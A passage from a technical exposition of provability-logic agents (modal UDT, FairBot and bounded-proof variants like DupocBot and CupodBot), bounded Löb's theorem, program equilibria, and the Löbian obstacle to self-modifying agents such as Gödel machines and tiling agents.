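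A commenter thought that this doesn't show T to be unwise. The agent that beats T has in effect been told the answer to a computation that is slightly too long for T, and T would do equally well if someone told it the answer too. Modal UDT bears this out. Take the evil problem for modal UDT using PA, with two actions, and let a second copy of modal UDT face the same world using PA+1:

| Level | Modal UDT with PA | Modal UDT with PA+1 |
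|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| 2 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 3 | action 1 | action 2 |
| 4 | action 1 | action 2 |

The agent with PA chooses action 1, which matches the world's prediction, and gets the second-best outcome. With one more axiom, the agent chooses action 2 and gets the best outcome.

Fallenstein proved that for every provably fair world, there are finitely many true axioms that make modal UDT choose optimally. For each action, the axioms state what an agent would receive if it always took that action. Since the world is provably fair, modal UDT can prove that it would receive the same outcome if it took that action. It therefore finds a proof that some action leads to the best achievable outcome, unless it has already stopped at a different proof. It can't have stopped at a false conclusion that an action leads to something better, because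 it would then take that action, and whatever it proves from true axioms is true.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the step of adding the right answers as axioms, which may look like cheating, with a weaker assumption. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory in a fair world if the proof system can prove what the rival does there and what outcome it gets. The comments on the paper remove the need for special axioms. Every formula without variables settles at some level n, so PA+n proves or refutes it, and a large enough n therefore suffices for any given world.

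How large n must be depends on the fair world, and no single n is large enough for all of them, because for each n, modal UDT with PA+n has its own evil problem. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a designer who must choose n before knowing the world.

### What the agent would have received

Fallenstein's theorem compares modal UDT with other agents in its place. *Third-person counterfactuals* instead proposes a definition of what modal UDT itself would have received for a different action. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The second condition excludes conditionals that hold merely because PA has refuted the action. If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes the action with the best outcome. The definition gives no answer for an action whose outcome PA leaves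 open.

Fallenstein then found a world where the definition gives an answer for both actions and one of the answers seems wrong. Action 2 always yields the second-best outcome. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields the worst. The condition looks harmless, since an agent that takes action 1 never meets it if PA is sound. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT does not:

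| Level | PA proves "the agent does not take action 1" | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | 2 | second-best |
| 2 | false | 2 | second-best |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the penalty applies. PA therefore proves that action 1 implies the worst outcome, and the agent stays with action 2. With a sound proof system, an action that the agent doesn't take can occur only in cases where some false statement of arithmetic holds. The troll at the bridge exploited the same weakness.

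With PA+1, modal UDT ignores level 0 and takes action 1, but one can change the world so that it also refers to proofs in PA+1. A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested an agent that starts with PA and moves up through PA+1, PA+2 and so on, up to some limit, whenever the weaker system leaves an outcome open. This wouldn't help here, because PA already gives a definite but bad answer about the outcome of action 1.

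### No best player of the Prisoner's Dilemma

It is hard even to define optimal play against other agents. One of the obstacles Barasz and colleagues describe is that for any two modal agents that don't always behave alike, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It rewards a foolish choice, and PrudentBot does badly against it. So no agent can be best against every opponent, and a useful definition would need a principled reason to exclude opponents like TrollBot.

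Allowing only modal agents as opponents can also hide an agent's weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot. But no modal agent can tell JustBot from FairBot, since the two always behave alike, so JustBot is as safe as FairBot if only modal agents count as opponents.

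The remaining obstacle is that some opponents cooperate only with agents that wait long enough. For each number K, there is an agent called WaitFairBot that defects at levels 0 to K and then cooperates if its opponent has cooperated from level K on. Up to level K, it behaves just like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level, so if K is large enough, it also settles on defection against WaitFairBot before WaitFairBot begins to cooperate. The agent could wait longer by using a stronger proof system, but a larger K would defeat it again.

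Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a useful notion of optimality despite these obstacles. They expect agents like TrollBot and JustBot would rarely arise naturally, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the rest, but they have no formal version of this argument.

### Verified provers for GL

The table is enough when every agent in the problem has a known formula. A theorem about all opponents contains variables, so it needs more than a single series of levels. One level may have several unrelated levels below it, and a variable can take a different value at each. GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true in every finite arrangement of this sort in which "below" is transitive and no level is below itself.

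In *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023) used the proof assistant HOL Light to check a proof of this fact. They also built a prover for GL inside HOL Light. If a formula is a theorem of GL, the prover produces a HOL Light theorem establishing this. If it isn't, the prover prints the information needed to construct a counterexample. HOL Light's small kernel checks every step of a successful proof, so a bug in the search can't produce a false theorem, a protection that the quickly written Haskell extension lacked.

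A formula for such a prover can contain the definitions of the agents. Let p stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and q for "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □⁺A for "A and □A". That the two FairBots cooperate is then the GL theorem

□⁺(p ↔ □q) ∧ □⁺(q ↔ □p) → (p ∧ q).

Maggesi and Perini Brogi's prover works backwards from the formula, using rules that track which levels are below which, until it has a proof or can go no further. They note that going through all the finite arrangements, a procedure based on their completeness proof, would need exponential memory, whereas deciding GL takes only polynomial memory. GL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, and no known algorithm is fast on all such problems. *A primer on provability logic* says this "sounds pretty bad", but the formulas that matter for agents may be short enough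 to decide quickly. When two known agents meet, there are no variables, and the table has at most one more row than there are boxed statements.

*A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light*, by Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, extends this prover to cover six other modal logics as well as GL. When the search fails, HOL Light now proves that the counterexample makes the formula false, so both positive and negative answers come with a proof. Bilotta and colleagues report that the new version is also substantially faster on GL.

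### What GL cannot express

In GL a statement is either provable or not, regardless of how long its proof is. As formulas, FairBot and modal UDT behave like programs with a halting oracle, but a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Barasz and colleagues state that versions with limited searches behave the same way for suitable limits, but the table doesn't show how large the limits must be.

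GL has no probabilities either. A modal agent can't prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a guaranteed $5, and the predictor in a modal version of Newcomb's problem can't be 99% accurate. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems. They expect it to introduce all the complications of bargaining, because players could then choose their moves at random.

Many worlds also can't be expressed in the language. The designer has to write the world as a formula made of connectives, boxes and the agent's actions, and PA has to be able to prove that the formula describes the program. To put Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem into GL, the designer must already know that the predictor's program is equivalent to the agent's, but finding this out was the hard part of the problem.

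A modal agent's definition also cannot include claims about all agents at once. Barasz and colleagues would like to study an agent that cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates in return and that no agent can exploit. GL cannot express "no agent" because it has no quantifiers. Adding them can leave the logic without a decision algorithm. Artemov and Vardanyan showed that no program can even list all the theorems of provability logic once it has the quantifiers of ordinary predicate logic.

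## Agents with a limit on proof length

A real agent checks all proofs of at most k symbols and then stops, where k is its proof budget. "P is provable" is then replaced by "P has a proof of at most k symbols", which is a different statement for each k. FairBot still cooperates with itself if k is large enough. Results that require one agent to prove that another agent's search failed are harder to recover, and some of these are still open problems.

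### Löb's theorem with a budget

Slepnev's argument about a program that looks for proofs of its own output used six length bounds chosen for that program. Andrew Critch turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He measures a proof by its symbols instead of its lines, since a three-line proof may have a line too long for any computer to store. The proof system S has to meet four conditions:

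- S can express every computable function. Without this it couldn't describe the programs.
- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, for instance in binary. The traditional notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so a sentence that merely mentions the budget k would be longer than k.
- S allows abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear only once in a proof.
- There is a computable function E such that whenever a statement has a proof of n symbols, S can verify this with a proof of at most E(n) symbols.

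**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k). Then there is a number k₀ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k₀.

The condition on f makes f(k) large enough for S to verify a proof whose length grows like log k. If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expects of practical systems, f only has to grow faster than log k. An agent that uses its whole budget has f(k) = k, which grows far faster than needed.

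The proof has the same structure as Slepnev's, but its length limits grow with k. Let n₁ grow faster than log k, n₂ faster than E(n₁), and f(k) faster than n₂, and let □₁ denote provability within n₁ symbols. As before, the diagonal lemma gives a formula B(k) for which S proves B(k) ↔ (□₁B(k) → p(k)).

1. Suppose □₁B(k). For large k, S can verify the proof of B(k) within n₂ symbols. Chaining the two proofs together with the equivalence gives a proof of p(k). Its length is n₁ + n₂ plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) for large k.
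2. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So □₁B(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to B(k).
3. S has now proved B(k) for all large k in a single proof of some fixed length N.
4. To get a proof for one particular k, add a line that puts k into the general result. The new proof has about 2N + log k symbols, which is less than n₁ for large k. So □₁B(k), and with step 2 this gives p(k).

The proof of B(k) fits within the limit stated in B(k) because the proof in step 3 treats k as a variable. N stays the same as k grows, and only the number of symbols needed to write k increases.

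### DupocBot and CupodBot

FairBot with a proof budget goes by the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
        "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)": return C
    return D
```

Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". The source code shows that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This implication is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k, so two copies cooperate when k is large. If k is too small for any such proof, both defect.

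Most people expect defection at every k. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed, after about five minutes of discussion, that the search would end without finding a proof. People usually reason that the first program must prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. B(k) avoids this regress by referring to its own provability once.

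The two players need not have the same budget or the same code. If one player's budget has more digits than fit in the other player's proofs, however, those proofs can't refer to the first player. Critch therefore gives each agent extra proof length that depends on the length of its opponent's source code. An agent is "G-fair" if S proves that it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold. If verification takes linear length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies Critch's condition.

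As with FairBot, no opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound. DupocBot cooperates only when it can prove, within its limit on proof length, that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues point out that it may therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to verify within that limit.

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", swaps the roles of cooperation and defection in DupocBot. It defects if it proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. With a budget of 10 symbols it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a budget of a billion it finds such a proof and defects. For large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot never exploits an opponent. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with "defects"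 in place of "cooperates".

Critch and colleagues also study a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot. A related program, DIMCID, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which seems a sensible precaution. Critch and colleagues include an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

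*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that this answer is wrong. Adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", since the condition is false. DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of this conditional, so a short enough proof that it defects would make it defect. By bounded Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent when k is large. The proof that DIMCID finds is spurious, like the one that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10. CIMCIC avoids this problem because it cooperates when it finds a proof of its conditional. The condition is then true, so its opponent also cooperates.

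### DupocBot against CupodBot

When DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, each program searches for a proof about the other, and no statement is obviously self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, written (D, C), but left this as an open problem. They had considered a symmetry argument, which is incomplete because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. The argument was that the programs are mirror images, so their actions should be opposite, and (C, D) is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. But if a system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for instance, a statement about C may have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about D.

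The 2026 paper removes this obstacle by using a proof system in which the two actions play identical roles. Its system S adds two constants to PA, c_C and c_D, which stand for the actions. The first new axiom is that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, in either order. The second is the same statement with the constants exchanged. Every symbol counts as 1 towards the length of a proof.

The argument then takes four steps:

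1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, the two new axioms turn into each other, and the rules of logic don't care which constant appears. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length.
2. Exchange C and D everywhere in both programs, including in the statements they search for. By step 1, each new search succeeds exactly when the old one did. So both programs now return the opposite of what they returned before.
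3. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The new match is therefore the old one with the players' seats swapped. The players can have reversed their actions and merely swapped seats only if they took opposite actions to begin with.
4. The outcome is therefore (C, D) or (D, C). Soundness excludes (C, D), because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

Step 2 needs care because statements refer to programs by code number, and exchanging two constants leaves a number unchanged. The paper therefore names each program by a short calculation that takes the constants as inputs, so exchanging the constants turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image.

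The outcome is (D, C) for every k, however small, because the argument depends only on the relative lengths of proofs. The argument assumes that S treats the actions symmetrically, so it doesn't determine the outcome for a system that treats them differently. It also assumes that the programs don't use the payoffs, which aren't symmetrical.

S also removes the need for Critch's assumptions. It extends PA, writes numbers in binary and doesn't use abbreviations. The polynomial bound that replaces linear-length verification has degree 16. This is enough because the theorem applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any such power is far below k once k is large enough. But k may have to be very large. Ignoring all constants, it doesn't stay above (log₂ k)¹⁶ until it passes 10³². Verification proofs may be much shorter than the bound, so DupocBot may start cooperating with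 itself at a far smaller k. The paper proves that a threshold exists but doesn't compute it.

### Proving that a search failed

In the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, both proof searches fail at every budget. DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates, so it defects. CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates. Both unproved statements are true, but each is true only because the program it describes exhausted its search.

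For any particular k, S can prove that a search failed, since checking every string of up to k symbols is a finite calculation. The proof may be longer than k, however. A short program, AntiBot, shows that no general method can keep all such proofs within the budget:

```
def AntiBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
        "AntiBot(k) plays D against AntiBot(k)": return C
    return D
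```

If AntiBot played a copy of itself and found a proof that the copy plays D, both would play C, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot plays D. The sentence "AntiBot plays D" is a version of Gödel's unprovable sentence with a limit on proof length: it is true, and S proves it, but only with a proof of more than k symbols. A proof that a search failed therefore cannot always fit within that search's length limit.

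It is unclear how long a proof that a search fails must be, relative to the search. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites a result due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. This bound allows the shortest proof to be much shorter or much longer than n symbols. The paper treats as open whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

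The outcomes of some matches depend on this question. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves that its opponent is, character for character, CupodBot(k), and otherwise it cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot at every budget, because the statement it tries to prove is false and a sound system can't prove it. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate.

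S can easily prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs. But DupocBot also has to prove that CupodTrollBot didn't find a proof that they are the same. S could derive a contradiction from such a proof in a few more lines, so ruling it out amounts to proving that S has no proof of a contradiction of up to about k symbols. DupocBot has only k symbols for this. The outcome is (C, C) if the proof fits and (D, C) if it doesn't.

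The paper shows that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(n) in only slightly more than n symbols, with the excess growing only like the square of log n. So if someone showed that proving Con(n) always takes at least 2n symbols, DupocBot would defect for all large k. A short proof of Con(n) would not by itself show that DupocBot cooperates, because the paper proves the implication in only one direction.

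The paper settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself. The programs include DupocBot, CupodBot and CupodTrollBot. The other nine pairings depend on proofs of this kind. One is the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, another open problem from 2022, which could end in (C, C), (C, D) or (D, D), depending on which proofs fit within the length limit.

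PrudentBot has the same difficulty with its second test, which checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Moving to PA+1 was enough for unlimited searches, but a bounded test requires a proof within the budget that the opponent's search failed. The 2026 paper analyses a PrudentBot that uses the same k for both tests. For large k, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the certificates fit within the budget, and otherwise defects against both. A larger budget for the second test might avoid the problem.

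The open question seems to make little difference to which strategies do well overall. The paper simulates populations of eight programs in which those that earn more become more common. Two of the pairings depend on whether a certificate fits. If it doesn't fit, all 1,000 random starting populations end in full cooperation. If it fits, 959 reach full cooperation and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

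### The cost of an exhaustive search

The programs in these theorems try every string. Critch and colleagues wrote such a search in Python, using the language's 100 printable characters, so each additional symbol multiplies the work by 100. Suppose that a computer could check a billion strings per second, whatever their length:

| Budget k | Strings of at most k symbols | Time to check them all |
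|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 4 months |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²³ years |

A budget of 10 is too small to prove even that DefectBot defects. The theorems therefore describe what these programs would return, and nobody can check them by exhaustive search.

Critch and colleagues reply that the proof of bounded Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the first string that both DupocBots try is the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only when such a proof exists, so against DefectBot, DupocBot still has to try every string before it defects. The designer of a practical version that uses heuristics would have to show that the heuristics find the proof that matters.

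### Simulating the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. If both players do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, the ε-grounded FairBot, is to cooperate outright with a small probability ε:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    return whatever opponent plays against GroundedFairBot
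```

When two copies meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.01, it has 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate, and the randomness affects only how long this takes.

An opponent that always defects exploits the program with probability ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. Constant defection then earns 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average. This doesn't exceed the 3 from cooperating if ε is at most 2/3, so a small ε leaves no incentive to defect. DupocBot is safer, since no opponent can exploit it.

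Programs that rely on such different methods might have failed to cooperate with each other, but Oesterheld shows that they do cooperate. Take DupocBot against GroundedFairBot:

1. If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, whether it makes its random move or copies its opponent.
3. So if PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates, and both programs do.

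CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the conditional it tries to prove, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code. GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so Oesterheld changes PrudentBot to require only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot then cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, assuming that PA+1 is consistent.

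Oesterheld works with unlimited proof searches and considers a limit on proof length a minor matter for these results. This seems reasonable for DupocBot and CIMCIC, since neither argument requires a proof that a search failed. He leaves open the details of a PrudentBot with limited proof searches.

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a well-ordered proof search can be faster, because one self-referential proof replaces the whole chain of simulations. Simulation also saves no computation when the opponent is a DupocBot that searches exhaustively, because GroundedFairBot has to run the whole search to simulate it.

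### Stopping a search early

DupocBot treats an unfinished search the same way whether a proof seemed close or hopeless. In 1995, Eric Horvitz and Adrian Klein proposed that a reasoner use the progress of an unfinished proof search to estimate how likely the theorem is to be true, and use that estimate to decide whether to continue.

As a simplified example, suppose that half of all opponents provably cooperate, and that a prover finds 80% of the existing proofs within a minute. If a minute passes without a proof, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If a second minute would turn up half of the remaining proofs, the chance of finding one in that minute is about 8%. If a proof raises the payoff from 1 for mutual defection to 3 for mutual cooperation, the second minute adds about 0.17 to the expected payoff, and the agent should stop after the first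 minute if another minute of computing costs more than that.

Such an estimate can't lead to exploitation if the agent uses it only to decide when to stop, since the agent still defects without a proof. An agent that cooperated because a proof seemed 90% likely would lose this protection. Stopping early can also prevent cooperation with an opponent that reads the agent's code. Two DupocBots cooperate because each can prove that the other would find a short enough proof. A stopping rule based on estimates makes this harder to prove, and makes it false if the agent would stop too soon. The estimate is also less reliable here than for ordinary mathematics, because whether the opponent cooperates may depend on when the agent stops searching.

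## Whether an agent can trust its own prover

An agent that runs out of time can leave the rest of the search to its later self or to a faster program that it builds. It then relies on proofs that nobody has found yet. A proof-based agent always trusts its prover in the sense that it acts on whatever the prover finds. Proving in advance that everything the prover finds later will be true is much harder because of Löb's theorem.

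### Approving a successor

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It uses a proof system T, such as PA with extra axioms that describe the dam. For each gate setting b, let Good(b) be the sentence "if the gates go to setting b, the dam does not overflow". The program changes the gates to b only after proving Good(b) in T. Otherwise it leaves them alone, which is safe.

Suppose that the program can also build a successor with faster hardware, the same system T and the same rule. It may do this only after proving that the successor won't let the dam overflow. The obvious proof would go as follows:

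1. From the successor's source code, T proves that if the successor chooses b, then it has found a proof of Good(b). So if it chooses b, then □Good(b).
2. The parent needs to prove that if the successor chooses b, then Good(b).
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, T must prove □Good(b) → Good(b) for every setting b that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a particular b only if it also proves Good(b).

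If T proved the implication for every setting, it would prove that every setting is good, including any that floods the valley. For the same reason, no consistent system can prove □P → P for all sentences P.

The parent can still accept a finished proof of Good(b) from the successor, because by checking each line it proves Good(b) itself. It can also approve a successor limited to ten settings if it has already proved all ten good. But in both cases the parent has to check every action, and it built a successor to avoid this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made the difficulty widely known with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They require that a parent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do, and call this the Vingean principle.

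If the successor reads only proofs of up to n symbols, T can prove each implication by going through all of those proofs. But unless the parent found a shorter argument, it would have to carry out the successor's whole search in advance.

### A chain of weaker systems

A stronger system can include axioms stating that whatever a weaker one proves is true. Let T₁ be T with such axioms about T. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T₁. They are stronger than the extra axiom PrudentBot uses, which states only that PA is consistent.

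A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only agents with a system weaker than T. If T₂ adds trust in T₁, T₃ adds trust in T₂, and so on, a parent that starts with T₁₀ has ten generations before its descendants are back at T. Starting with the union of all these systems doesn't help, because the first successor has to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves n generations. Any longer series indexed by ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past infinity, also runs out, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

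Each successor in the chain can also prove less than the one before it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually. For each particular height, PA can prove that every hydra of that height dies, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. It can if we add axioms stating that PA's theorems are true. A late successor may therefore fail at a problem that the first agent could solve.

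### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that can rewrite its own software based on a proof. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

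The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, and tries to prove a "target theorem" about a time t₁ slightly in the future:

utility of switching to switchprog at t₁ > utility of keeping the current code at t₁

If the machine finds a proof early enough, it waits until t₁ and then runs switchprog, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another.

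His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its conclusion needs the target theorem to be true. A consistent system with a false axiom about the environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The search runs short programs that generate proofs, which is more selective than listing every string. It gives each program w a share of the time proportional to a probability P(w). If some w would find a proof in n steps, the search takes at most about n/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) is constant for a given w, but it can be large. For a program of ten instructions, each equally likely to be any of 16, it is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion.

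Some rewrites don't involve the obstacle. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase, while the environment gives a reward for each lever press. A short proof can show that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. The value of this rewrite doesn't depend on any theorem the new code might prove.

Now suppose that the rewrite is another Gödel machine with a slightly different proof searcher. The new machine will rewrite itself again whenever it finds a suitable proof. To evaluate the new machine, the current one must show that those later proofs lead to good rewrites, which is step 3 of the dam controller's argument. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show in a model based on formal logic that an agent reasoning this way can be unable to justify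 even obviously safe rewrites. A target theorem covers all the further rewrites that the new code will make, which Schmidhuber presents as a strength but which also makes the theorem hard to prove.

The target theorem only compares two programs, which may help because both rely on their own later proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile, without calculating the utility of either version. However, if some of the searcher's later theorems were false, finding them sooner could do harm, and the machine can't rule this out in general. A reader on LessWrong asked whether a Gödel machine would ever improve itself even once, and neither he nor the person who replied could answer.

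Schmidhuber also grants that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. Later work on an implementation includes Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), which deals with how a running program can inspect and change all of its own code, a separate problem from trusting the new code's proofs.

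### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that can approve successors as strong as themselves, which can approve successors in turn. They call this tiling because the same design repeats. One idea is to reverse the direction of trust, using an infinite series of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, … in which each system has axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. A parent with S₀ builds a successor with S₁, which can build one with S₂, and so on.

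In this simple form the systems are inconsistent. They differ only in their numbering, so S₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns a proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. So S₁ proves every statement that S₀ proves, as long as the statement doesn't mention the indices. Because S₀ trusts S₁, it can prove its own soundness for these statements, and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this by having Sₙ trust the next system only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. S₀ can check this condition for any particular n by calculation, but it can't prove it for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. S₀ can therefore no longer raise all the indices at once. The resulting systems are consistent, and each trusts a successor of the same strength.

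The drawback is that S₀ also proves that some n *does* code a contradiction in ZF, because S₀ can prove that the old argument would otherwise apply and lead to a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this theorem is false, and S₀ is consistent but unsound, like the version of PA that makes Slepnev's oracle agent take the same action in every world.

This kind of trust can also make an agent put off an important task forever, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a gate motor must be repaired eventually, but any day will do. Today's agent can leave the repair to its successor, which will act only on a proof that the repair eventually happens. Today's agent trusts this proof in advance, so it concludes that the repair will happen and does nothing. Each successor reasons the same way, so the motor is never repaired, even though every agent has proved that it will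 be.

Another construction avoids false theorems by adding a number κ to the system, with no assumption about its value except that it is 0 or more. The new axiom states that if κ is positive and the system proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true. All agents can use the same system because none of them knows the value of κ.

For the dam, let the goal be "no overflow for the next κ days". The parent considers two cases:

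1. If κ is 0, the goal covers no days and is trivially met.
2. If κ is positive, the parent checks that the first day is safe. From the second day on, the successor acts only on a proof of no overflow for κ days. By the axiom, there will really be no overflow for κ − 1 days. Together with the first day, this makes κ days.

The parent can therefore approve the successor without knowing κ. The system is consistent, since with κ = 0 the new axiom has no effect. Induction also shows that κ could be any whole number, so from outside the system, the dam is safe for any number of days. The agent doesn't put off the repair either, because to rely on the successor's proof that someone will repair the motor, it would have to prove that κ is positive, which it can't do.

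The weakness is that κ has no clear meaning for the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both constructions as technical demonstrations that tiling is possible, and don't recommend either as a set of beliefs for a real agent.

### Reflection in a proof assistant

In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar brought some of this into HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL) closely related to HOL Light. Higher-order logic allows statements about all properties and functions, not only about individual objects. For a given statement φ, their tool produces a checked theorem that if HOL proves φ, then φ.

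The theorem depends on the extra assumption that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. This assumption makes it possible to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and further proofs show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system with the assumption proves the soundness only of the system without it.

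This is one step down the chain of weaker systems. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and showed how to extend their method to verify systems that replace themselves. The work provides a form of inference that such a system would need, but not an agent that looks for better successors and installs them.

### Trust based on probabilities

An agent may not need certainty about its successor's conclusions. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes Paul Christiano's idea for a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the system gives a statement φ a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range.

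The post illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which would be true if the probability were 29% and false if it were 30%. Christiano's system assigns it 30% but is uncertain of the exact figure. The system is certain that the figure lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and assigns about a 30% chance that it is just under 0.3.

Yudkowsky said that this did not yet resolve the obstacle. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them. In the comments, a reader showed that an agent with such probabilities can still make the mistake of the five-and-ten problem. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%". One option pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while the other always pays 5. An agent can give G a probability of 10%, which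 makes the first option worth 9, and still be certain that it will take the 5. Its probability for G given that it takes the first option may be above 50%, which makes that option look worth less than 5.

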